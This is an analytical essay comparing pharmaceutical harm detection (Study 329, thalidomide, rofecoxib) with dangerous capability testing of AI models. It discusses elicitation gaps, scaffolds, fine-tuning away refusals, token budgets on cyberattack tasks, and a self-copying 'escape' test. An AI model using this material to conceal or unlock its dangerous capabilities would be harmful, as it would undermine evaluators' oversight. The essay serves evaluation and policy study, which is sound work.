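# Limits of the Drug-Harms Analogy for Dangerous Capability Testing of AI Models

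## Hidden drug harms and the comparison with AI testing

The drug-harms analogy compares testing artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities with testing drugs for harms. Drug companies run most of the trials of their own products, and some have underreported the harms they found. AI developers likewise run most of the tests used to judge whether their models are dangerous. People who draw the comparison conclude that AI testing needs the controls that governments and journals have put on drug trials. Whether that follows depends on the details of both kinds of test.

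### From trial to pharmacy

A new drug is tested in phases. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose the body tolerates. In phase 2, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients and look for signs that it works. Phase 3 is larger still, and is usually a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo (a dummy pill) or an older treatment. If the trial is double-blind, neither the patients nor their clinicians know who got which. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, a later difference too large to be luck is evidence that the drug caused it.

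Throughout a trial, clinicians record adverse events. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence in a person who has taken a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Clinicians therefore don't have to decide whether a fall or a bad night came from the pill. They write it down, and researchers later compare the groups to determine whether the drug was the cause.

The company then takes its results to a regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA weighs the drug's benefits against its risks for a stated use, then approves or refuses it. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, describes how agency staff and the manufacturer agree on "end points", the measures used to decide whether the drug has done what its maker claims. Once the drug is on sale, doctors may also prescribe it "off-label", for patients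 or illnesses that the approval does not cover. The FDA keeps collecting reports of harm, though the AI Now Institute judges the agency's powers to be much weaker at this stage than before approval.

The sponsor is the company that pays for and usually runs a trial of its own product. Public bodies fund trials too, but sponsors pay for most of the trials that support applications for approval. A sponsor typically writes the protocol (the plan of the trial), recruits the clinics, holds the data and contributes to the journal article.

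### Testing a model for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is something a model can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack or guiding weapons work, that would help cause severe harm. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model has one, and developers usually run it before release. The testers might ask the model to break into a practice computer network, or ask it questions that a virologist would need to answer when an experiment goes wrong. They score the attempts and compare the score with a threshold, often one from the developer's own safety policy. The result influences whether the company releases the model and with what safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that stop users from reaching a capability the model has.

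The developer's own staff do most of this work. Some developers also let in outside testers, such as government institutes and non-profit groups, on terms the developer largely sets. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the phrase "dangerous capability evaluations" in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, giving the example of a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild". The AI Now Institute quotes his testimony among several calls for an FDA-style regime.

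An adverse drug event has already happened to someone by the time clinicians record it. A dangerous capability is a model's potential to cause harm, and a good evaluation detects it before anyone has been harmed.

### Study 329

Between 1994 and 1997, psychiatrists at 12 North American centres enrolled 275 depressed adolescents, aged 12 to 18, in Study 329, a trial sponsored by SmithKline Beecham, later GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). For eight weeks, 93 patients took the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil), 95 took imipramine, an older antidepressant, and 87 took a placebo.

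*Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* (Keller, Ryan and colleagues, 2001) concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective". Two of the article's 22 authors worked for the drug's manufacturer. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an account of ghostwriting in medicine, a writer at a medical communications firm wrote all the drafts from a summary of the manufacturer's report, with limited input from the named authors.

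Fourteen years later, outside researchers reanalysed the trial's records in *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015). They used the company's clinical study report, an internal document, and part of the 77,000 pages of case report forms, on which clinic staff had recorded what happened to each patient. They recoded the adverse events from the clinicians' original words, without knowing which drug the patient had taken. They found that neither drug beat placebo on any outcome specified in advance in the protocol. The table gives their comparison of how many patients showed suicidal or self-injurious behaviour.

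| Source of the count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, Keller and colleagues | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis, Le Noury and colleagues | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The counts of 5 and 11 may not be directly comparable, because the reanalysis includes the taper (the week or two in which patients came off the drug) and the company's count seems not to. One imipramine case and one placebo case are only "possible". Le Noury and colleagues say that other reasonable choices would give other figures, and they ran no statistical tests on harms.

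There is something odder in the table, though. Relative to the size of the groups, suicidal behaviour was about 4.7 times as common on paroxetine as on placebo in the 2001 numbers, and about 5.1 times as common in the 2015 numbers. (With one or two placebo cases, neither ratio is at all precise.) So the lopsidedness was in the published article from the start. Readers missed it because of how the article presented it, and the reanalysis makes it possible to follow the harm as it drops out of sight, step by step:

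- **Copying.** Staff did not carry every event over from the forms to the company's listing. For the 31 paroxetine patients whose forms the reanalysts checked, the forms held 159 adverse events and the listing 136. Twelve of the 23 missing events were psychiatric.
- **Naming.** The company's coding dictionary put suicidal thoughts and acts under "emotional lability". The 2001 table of adverse effects has a row for emotional lability, between dizziness and hostility, and no row for suicidal behaviour. The explanation that the term could cover suicidal thoughts or gestures comes in a parenthesis in the text.
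- **Grouping.** Keller and colleagues listed psychiatric events together with headache and dizziness as "nervous system" effects, which gives 115 events on paroxetine against 65 on placebo. Take out headache and dizziness, which were common in every group, and 61 remain against 15.
- **Cutting off.** The article left out any adverse event that occurred in fewer than 5% of patients. A problem that coders had spread over several names could fall below the line under each of them.
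- **Explaining.** Eleven paroxetine patients had serious adverse events, against two on placebo. The treating doctors put only one of the eleven down to the drug, and that one was a headache. Keller and colleagues then wrote that causality could not be "determined conclusively", although the purpose of randomising patients is to spare everyone this kind of case-by-case guess.

Over all types of adverse event, the article gave 265 for paroxetine, the company's report 338 and the reanalysis 481.

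Doshi (2015), in *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*, reports that an FDA reviewer called Study 329 "a failed trial" in 2002. That year, doctors wrote more than two million off-label prescriptions of the drug for American children and adolescents, by the New York attorney general's count, after a marketing campaign that used the study to advertise the drug's efficacy and safety. GSK agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal did not attach its expression of concern to the Study 329 article until 2025.

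GSK has never accepted this reading. It told the reanalysts that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". Some of the reanalysts had competing interests. One had been an expert witness against GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another for analysis in a class action over this study. They also checked only 93 of the 275 case report forms, because the company let them see the forms only one page at a time through a remote screen. However, their efficacy figures match the company's, and they published their coding so that others could redo it. Underreporting is not limited to Study 329. Le Noury and colleagues cite an examination of 142 trials of psychiatric drugs in which 94 of the 151 deaths listed in trial summaries were missing from the journal articles.

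### The argument from analogy

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The sponsor of a drug trial has an interest in finding little harm.
2. The sponsor controls the design of the trial, the counting of adverse events and the publication of results.
3. As a result, doctors and patients did not learn of harms that the drugs were doing.
4. The developer of an AI model holds the same position. It gains when its tests find no dangerous capability, and it controls how its staff design, score and publish those tests.
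5. Therefore the remedies for drug trials, such as public registration and full reporting, should apply to AI tests.

Most of the steps in Study 329 were ordinary. Companies have in-house coding dictionaries, a 5% cut-off keeps a table short, and doctors who treat depressed teenagers tend to blame the depression for adverse events. Each choice has an innocent explanation, but all of them made the drug look safer. Someone who wants a reassuring answer and makes many small decisions along the way can reach it without lying. The comparison with AI testing therefore doesn't depend on accusing AI companies of being as dishonest as the worst drug companies, an accusation that is easy to dismiss.

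The FDA's history strengthens the argument. By 2001 drug sponsors were already under considerable outside control. They had to write a protocol and submit their evidence to an agency that, as the AI Now Institute stresses, analyzes company data itself and sometimes contradicts the company. That check did some good here, because the FDA's reviewer judged the trial a failure in 2002, while journal readers had only the claim that the drug was "effective". Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* notes that the FDA had issued a warning about paroxetine for depressed children and adolescents more than a decade before the reanalysis.

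When the AI Now Institute wrote in 2024, AI developers in the United States faced much less oversight than drug companies. Many AI systems went through no standardised evaluation before deployment. Companies favoured "red-teaming", in which people attack or misuse a model to find its weak points, and they chose their own metrics and procedures for it. The institute describes this as companies saying "Trust us, we've done our homework." It would put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, as drug approval does. It expects this to make AI less opaque as well as catch bad products, because drug companies investigated how their drugs work when they could not sell them without evidence. On this view, AI testing is where drug testing was before the scandals, and there is no good reason to wait for an AI equivalent of Study 329 before requiring such evidence.

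The institute calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and takes no position on whether a new agency is needed. It thinks the FDA's approach would work best for finished applications with a definite purpose. It sees "potentially intractable challenges" in applying the approach to "foundation models", the general-purpose systems on which others build their products. One of these challenges is how to identify the range of possible harms in advance by testing. This is a problem for the analogy, because the models that developers put through dangerous capability evaluations are general-purpose ones.

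### Incentives and detection

The five steps run together two claims that need different support.

One argument is about incentives. A party that gains from a clean result and controls the test produces weaker evidence than a party with nothing at stake. This is true however harm comes to light, and it applies to a carmaker measuring its own exhaust fumes or a firm auditing its own books as well as to an AI developer. Study 329 illustrates the argument, but the argument doesn't depend on drug trials. One could argue that it is weaker for AI, since a model that is good at finding security flaws is worth money to honest customers, and a developer has its own reasons to fear a disaster. But a drug company can also face lawsuits and disgrace when its product does harm, and the 2001 table still did not list suicidal behaviour.

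The other claim is that the harm was there to find, and that better rules for recording and reporting would have revealed it. This was plainly true in Study 329. A teenager became suicidal, and someone at the clinic wrote it on a form. The company could file the event under a bland name, and the published article could leave it out of a table, but the event had still happened, and outsiders who obtained the form in the 2010s could read about it.

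Suppose a developer asks a model to break into a practice network and the model fails. The testers may have given it poor tools, or stopped after an hour when a day would have been enough. If so, they put too little effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. The developer has not mislabelled or withheld anything. Publishing the full record would usefully show outsiders how hard the testers had tried, but the record would not contain a successful break-in, because none took place. To discover that the model can break in, outsiders would need access to the model itself and would have to try harder than the developer did.

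Anyone who wants to apply the remedies from drug trials to AI testing has to show that dangerous capabilities are detected in a similar enough way to adverse events for the same rules to expose them. Detecting adverse events is itself less simple than the archive of Study 329 makes it look. The study's protocol required investigators to find them by asking something like "Do you feel different in any way since starting the new treatment?" The records therefore depended on what depressed adolescents had noticed that week and were willing to tell a psychiatrist.

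## How far drug harms surface on their own

A drug can harm a patient without anyone wanting, expecting or watching for it, but turning that harm into evidence about the drug takes effort that people often don't make. If a pill causes a heart attack, someone has to notice it, suspect the pill rather than the patient's age or diet, and record the suspicion where others will find it. This limits the supposed contrast between drug harms, which show themselves in patients, and model capabilities, which stay hidden until someone looks for them.

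The effort needed to detect a drug's harm depends heavily on how much the harm stands out from the illnesses people have anyway. Thalidomide and rofecoxib are near opposite extremes.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s. Routine tests on rodents had found it non-toxic, according to *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy*. It also relieved nausea, so doctors gave it to women with morning sickness, sometimes from free sample packets. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a review of the drug's history, it reached 46 countries and was advertised as completely safe until the ban in November 1961. Taken between about day 35 and day 49 of pregnancy, thalidomide blocks the growth of the embryo's arms and legs.

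Around 1960, doctors in Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium began to see many newborn babies with phocomelia, in this case hands attached directly to the shoulders. The condition had been so rare that they knew at once something was wrong, but not what. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biographical article about the American cardiologist, reports that people considered a genetic condition, pollution and nuclear radiation as possible causes. Widukind Lenz, a German physician and geneticist, did not connect the malformations with thalidomide until November 1961. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* credits McBride, in Australia, with suggesting the same link at about that time. It reports that some 10,000 children had been affected by the time the drug came off the market.

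This case is about as close as a drug harm comes to surfacing on its own. The injury was visible at birth and had hardly any other common cause, and clinicians in ordinary practice raised the alarm. Even so, they took a year or more after noticing the injury to identify the drug responsible, and pregnant women kept taking it in the meantime.

### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller used mainly for arthritis. More than 80 million people took it between its launch in May 1999 and its withdrawal in September 2004 (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*). It caused heart attacks, but elderly people with arthritis also have them without the drug, so a doctor whose patient had one saw nothing unusual.

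The extra heart attacks became clear when researchers counted them in randomised groups. Merck's VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, mainly to see which did less damage to the stomach and gut. A later Merck trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 people to see whether the drug prevented bowel polyps from returning. Neither trial was mainly about the heart, but staff in both recorded cardiovascular events. In the table, a person-year is one person followed for one year.

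| Trial and group | Heart attacks | Person-years | Heart attacks per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR, rofecoxib | 20 | 2,698 | 7.4 |
| VIGOR, naproxen | 4 | 2,699 | 1.5 |
| APPROVe, rofecoxib | 21 | 3,059 | 6.9 |
| APPROVe, placebo | 9 | 3,327 | 2.7 |

The VIGOR figures come from *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), a notice by the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* about an article the journal published in November 2000. The article left out three of the 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib, although at least two of its authors had known about them for four and a half months when it was published. Including the three raises the rate of heart attacks on rofecoxib from 4.25 to 5 times the rate on naproxen.

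So the omission hid little of the difference, much as in Study 329. The article's explanation did more to obscure it. The article presented the gap as a reduction in risk on naproxen and suggested that naproxen might protect the heart as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its data could not show whether rofecoxib raised the risk or naproxen lowered it.

APPROVe did have a placebo group. In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) counted all thrombotic events, which are caused by blood clots and include heart attacks and most strokes. These occurred in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 against 0.78 per 100 patient-years. The relative risk was 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.19 to 3.11. Merck withdrew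 the drug the same month that the safety board and steering committee had the trial stopped.

At these rates, a doctor with 100 patients on rofecoxib for a year would have seen less than one extra event, which even an alert doctor could not have detected. Counting the events in APPROVe also took organised work. Doctors at the clinics reported serious thrombotic events in 121 patients, and outside committees that didn't know which patients had taken the drug reviewed the source documents and confirmed them in 72.

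Some people outside the rofecoxib trials did suspect harm. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way* found that heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of the reactions reported for the drug from 1999 onwards. Physicians sent in most of the reports before the VIGOR article appeared, and lawyers sent in more and more afterwards. By February 2001 the FDA had prepared two reports of its own on possible cardiovascular harm, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, but it asked Merck only to add precautions to the label.

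Still, most reports came late. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's international database of suspected drug reactions and found 2,422 reports of acute heart attacks on rofecoxib. About 93% of these heart attacks had happened before the drug was withdrawn, whether or not anyone blamed it at the time, but people reported them only after the risk had become public. The search left out the plain term "myocardial infarction", the medical name for a heart attack, so it must have missed some reports, perhaps including early ones.

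Rofecoxib's harms were also in patients' files all along, as heart attacks. Patadia and colleagues examined the health records of some 30 million Europeans and found a strong association with the drug that was already visible by the third quarter of 2000. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records to compare each patient's use of rofecoxib in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier periods. The association appeared in the data within two years of launch. This method exaggerates the risk while prescriptions are rising, as they do for a new drug. A more conventional comparison with matched patients needed three years. Both teams also knew beforehand which drug and which harm to look for, an advantage nobody had in 2000. Hospitals and family doctors had recorded the events for their own purposes, but someone still had to compare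 them with the prescriptions.

### How many reactions go unreported

After a drug goes on sale, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports of suspected harm, which patients, clinicians or companies send in outside any study. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that measured how many reactions this system misses. In each study, researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported. The median estimate was that 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

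Later work gives no reason to think that under-reporting has gone away, but it doesn't establish a single rate. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared the number of reports to the FDA with the number expected from prescriptions and known rates of harm, and found that most combinations of drug and reaction were significantly under-reported. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* says that no current estimates exist for that country.

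Even severe and distinctive drug injuries can go largely unreported, although thalidomide's did come to light. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a hard-to-miss reaction, usually to a drug, in which the skin dies and peels away in sheets. Of 674 episodes in Canada over six years, clinicians reported 4% to the national monitoring programme, according to a study cited in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The doctors treating these patients presumably recognised the condition.

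Drug harms can also go unreported because clinicians don't recognise them. In a Finnish survey of health professionals, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*, 78% of the 55 people who had never reported a reaction said they would have done so if they had ever recognised one. Among the 77 who had reported at least once, only 51% said they always did, so about half had noticed reactions and left some unreported. A campaign urging clinicians to fill in forms might get more of the noticed reactions reported, but it would do little about those that clinicians don't recognise.

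### What a trial of a given size can find

Under-reporting is a smaller worry within a trial, where staff ask every patient about adverse events, but the number of patients limits which harms a trial can detect. If a harm affects each patient with probability p, the chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A trial in which no patient has the harm can't rule it out, but it can rule out values of p high enough to make that result very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance of less than 5%, the highest value of p not ruled out is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

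By the rule of three, if no events occur in n patients, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance recommends this rule over the rate of spontaneous reports when a company has to state how frequent a newly discovered reaction is.

If 3,000 patients try a drug and none has liver failure, the rule of three puts the rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The true rate could still be 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one case, so about three in four such trials would show none. If a million people then took the drug, about 100 would have liver failure. The company would need to test about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case beforehand.

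A single case may also prove nothing. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a safety study of an inhaled painkiller, planned with 1,250 patients on the drug. If none of them had suffered a liver event, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver events in such a population even without the drug, so they added groups of patients who had not taken it. The rule is useful for injuries like phocomelia, which hardly occur otherwise, but it would not have helped with rofecoxib, because some users would have had heart attacks anyway.

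*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise drug studies, recommends checking any claim that no harm occurred by asking how thorough the methods for detecting it were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. It assumes that an event would have been detected if it had happened, and that the patients in the trial are roughly a random sample of the people who will take the drug later.

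For drugs, this second assumption is roughly true. Future patients will take the same compound at about the same dose, their bodies will respond much as the trial patients' did, and none of them will be trying to cause a bad reaction. But trials can leave out people who later take the drug. APPROVe excluded people who had had a heart attack within the past year or whose blood pressure was badly out of control, and doctors may well prescribe a painkiller to such people. With thalidomide, the assumption could fail completely. A trial in 30,000 men would have produced no malformed babies, but the resulting bound of 1 in 10,000 would not have applied to a woman in the sixth week of pregnancy.

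In AI testing the assumption fails for a different reason. If a model fails 3,000 times to break into a practice network, the rule of three puts its success rate below 1 in 1,000 for similar attempts. An attacker who puts more effort into elicitation than the testers did may succeed far more often, and the 3,000 failures can't be used to estimate that attacker's success rate.

### Drug tests that provoke harm

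Some drug tests are an exception because researchers deliberately go beyond what any doctor would prescribe, in order to see whether harm appears.

The usual example is the thorough QT study. The QT interval is the part of a heartbeat on an electrocardiogram during which the lower chambers of the heart fire and then recharge. Some drugs lengthen it, which can trigger a fatal abnormal heart rhythm. *Thorough QT Study on the Effect of Therapeutic and Supratherapeutic Dosing* describes one such study, of the drug givinostat. Healthy volunteers took four treatments in random order, with a week between doses: 100 mg of givinostat (the therapeutic dose), 300 mg of givinostat, a placebo, and moxifloxacin, an antibiotic known to lengthen the interval slightly.

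Moxifloxacin is the positive control. If the researchers can't detect its effect, a clean result for the new drug is worthless. *Treatment with Volanesorsen, a 2′-O-Methoxyethyl-Modified Antisense Oligonucleotide Targeting APOC3 mRNA* applies the international guideline to another drug. Moxifloxacin lengthened the QT interval by clearly more than 5 milliseconds, so the test was sensitive enough. Volanesorsen passed because the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for its effect stayed below 10 milliseconds at every time point.

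These studies closely resemble dangerous capability evaluations. The researchers induce an effect that might not appear at ordinary doses so that they can learn what the drug could do under bad conditions. But they know which organ to watch, which interval to measure and roughly where to stop, since there is little to learn from exposures beyond the worst a patient could plausibly have. In *Evaluation of the Effect of Momelotinib on Cardiac Repolarization*, the top dose was 800 mg, four times the approved dose, because it produced higher exposure than researchers had seen when patients took the drug with others that interact with it.

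AI testers can partly copy the positive control used in drug testing, for instance by giving the same task to a model known to manage it. This would show that the task is possible and the scoring works, but not that the test had measured the new model's full ability. For that, testers would need an equivalent of the highest dose, and it is not obvious what that would be when later users can have better tools, more computing power or a better plan.

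Drug harms arise in ordinary use, though recording them takes effort. A person usually has to set out to use an AI model's dangerous capability, so it often takes effort to make the harm happen at all. Models can also do damage that nobody asked for during ordinary work, and those cases are much like drug harms.

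## Why dangerous capabilities have to be drawn out

A capability is a disposition, meaning a fact about what something would do under the right conditions. Sugar in a dry jar is soluble although none of it is dissolving. Likewise, a model that could break into a company's network has that capability while it drafts a speech, and would still have it if nobody ever asked it to use it. Unlike an adverse event, a capability leaves nothing to record until someone creates the conditions that trigger it or they arise by chance.

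### The means of elicitation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ways to get more out of a model after training. Testers can word the prompt so that the model plans its work or splits the task into parts. They can connect the model to tools such as a command line or the internet, or collect several answers and keep the best. They can also put it inside a scaffold, a program that runs the model in a loop, feeds back the result of each action and prompts it for the next. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

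Released models refuse many dangerous requests, so a tester who has only the public version may measure those refusals and learn little about what the model can do. Testers with deeper access can fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task) or ask the developer for a version without refusal training.

Human help can also draw out a capability. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that an AI agent (a model that acts through tools) may fail a test because of a CAPTCHA or usage limit unrelated to the skill being tested. An attacker would solve the CAPTCHA by hand and let the agent continue. Automated tests with hundreds of tasks rarely allow for such help.

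The elicitation gap can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo on a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. The model exploited 5% of them in the original test. When another team gave it a better scaffold, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several, which nobody could have discovered by rereading the first team's transcripts.

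### Toxicity is a disposition too

One could object that this doesn't distinguish AI testing from drug testing, because a drug's toxicity is also a disposition. Thalidomide was dangerous to embryos before any pregnant woman had taken it, although tests on rodents had not shown the danger.

The objection is right about dispositions, but the conditions that trigger them differ. Patients triggered the toxicity of thalidomide and rofecoxib by taking the drugs as their doctors advised. Ordinary use of a model triggers many faults, but it seldom includes an attempt to take over a corporate network. Someone has to want to make that attempt, set up the tools and pay for the computing.

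Some medicines have dangers of this second kind. Criminals can turn the decongestant pseudoephedrine into methamphetamine. Even an honest clinical trial of cold tablets would not have revealed this, because the patients took the tablets to treat colds.

It is unclear how much skill it takes to draw out a dangerous capability. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes tests of seven models on two simulated targets, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise and an industrial control system that takes seven. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and this required no particular technical sophistication from the operator. For recent models and this kind of task, then, someone with intent and money may be able to achieve much of what took skilled effort with GPT-4 Turbo. In other kinds of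 work, novices can still have trouble getting useful help from a model.

### What a larger token budget reveals

Tokens are the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes, and most tests stop an attempt after a set number of them. In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, published an experiment on how much this cap matters. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation ran some of its private hacking tasks on models from November 2025 and earlier, with far higher caps than testers usually set. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and a summarising tool let the models keep track of their earlier work. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Earlier models had tended to get stuck quickly, so testers had lost little by setting a low cap. AISI warns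 that it made too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) then combined these cyber results with new experiments in other fields. They used 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Ten models from April 2025 to April 2026 made five attempts at each task, again with a cap of 50 million tokens. At that cap, the success rates of all ten models were still rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

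AISI also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, it went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The estimated trend of progress across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

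The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it seems to extend the fitted curve beyond anything the models attempted. AISI's longest task takes a human 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. But the direction of the effect is easy to explain, because AISI found that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a human needs, so a token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. On one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens.

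AISI had a sensible reason for its old cap of 2.5 million tokens. The cap kept results comparable, and ITPro reports that without it success rates became too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The 5% cut-off in the Study 329 article was also a defensible convention, but it removed events that clinics had already recorded, whereas a token cap ends the attempt before there is an event to record.

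### Where more tokens bought little

More computing does not help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, comparing their scores at testers' usual computing budgets with their scores at much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
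| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains in software engineering are unsurprising, since the usual budgets there were already large. HealthBench is the real exception. Its usual budget is tiny, yet the score barely changed when the researchers allowed more than 600 times as much. All six models had levelled off within the usual budget.

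Even so, the flat line on HealthBench doesn't show that testers had reached the models' limit. When McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit further answers and counted its best one, the share of attempts that beat the median score rose by about 14 points, nearly all of it within three submissions. A user who can't tell which of three answers is best would not get all of that gain. The researchers leave open whether the models lacked the medical knowledge, the automatic grader had stopped registering improvements, or the scaffold didn't suit the task.

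AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. This fits the results on HealthBench, where the models had no tools. But it can't be the full explanation, because models also had no tools for Humanity's Last Exam and still gained a good deal. Extra computing doesn't help with every cybersecurity task either. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success rose with spending on an offensive benchmark, but that extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive one, where the agent investigates an attack. Often the agent had already missed the crucial clue and kept searching.

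The jump from 2 to 14 hours therefore shouldn't be used as a correction factor for all dangerous capability evaluations. Somebody who asks a model about laboratory work may have no quick way to check the answer. The elicitation gap from token budgets could be much smaller there, but these benchmarks don't show whether it is.

### A dose with no fixed maximum

Heart-rhythm studies can test a drug above the highest dose anyone will plausibly use because a patient's exposure has a practical limit. The body absorbs and clears the drug at certain rates, other medicines can raise the exposure by only a certain amount, and patients have no reason to want more. The method suits token budgets less well, because an attacker who uses twenty times as many tokens may get more of what he wants, whereas someone who takes twenty times the dose of a painkiller is likely to be harmed by it.

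Nor does a physical limit come into view at the budgets testers use. AISI mentions a programming test on which a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not. The restraint on spending is diminishing returns. In AISI's experiment with Irregular, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

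AISI gives an illustration in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the tokens double. If that rate held, reaching 60% would take another 5.6 doublings, or about 2.4 billion tokens, though the gains must eventually shrink because no success rate can exceed 100%. Attempts capped at 50 million tokens cost AISI $10 on average and always less than $60. Even at $60 per 50 million, 2.4 billion tokens would cost less than $3,000. Costs grow faster for testers than for an attacker, because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each, while an attacker needs one success.

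Prices also fall, and AISI notes that a capability that is prohibitively expensive to use today may become cheap later. If a tester sets the budget at what a small criminal group could afford this year, the dose tested will be too low for next year's group, even though the model hasn't changed. The worst plausible exposure to a heart drug doesn't rise over time in this way.

Reporting the whole curve of success against tokens, as AISI and McFadyen and colleagues recommend, is better than choosing one large token budget. If the curve is still rising at the end, readers know that the last score is too low. If it has flattened, they have some evidence that more tokens used the same way would not help.

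### What success and failure prove

The asymmetry between success and failure follows from the definition of a capability. Let p(e) be the model's success rate at some task when people use elicitation method e, which includes the prompt, tools, training and token budget. The model's capability at the task, C, is the highest value of p(e) over all possible methods. Testers try a few of these methods, and the best gives a success rate L, which can't be greater than C. L is therefore a lower bound on the capability, and C − L is the elicitation gap.

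One clear success proves that the model can do the task, because the claim was only that some method works, but even after a hundred failures, another attempt might succeed. If all the attempts used the same method, the rule of three limits p(e) only for that method.

AI testers can learn a great deal from one run, because a model doesn't break into a practice network by coincidence. A single heart attack on rofecoxib, by contrast, proved very little, because it might have happened without the drug. Kapoor and colleagues point out that testers need many tasks to estimate average performance, but need the best case to find out what is possible. In one of their examples, Anthropic's agents built a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on that single project, a sum that would rarely be worth spending on a drug trial with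 one patient.

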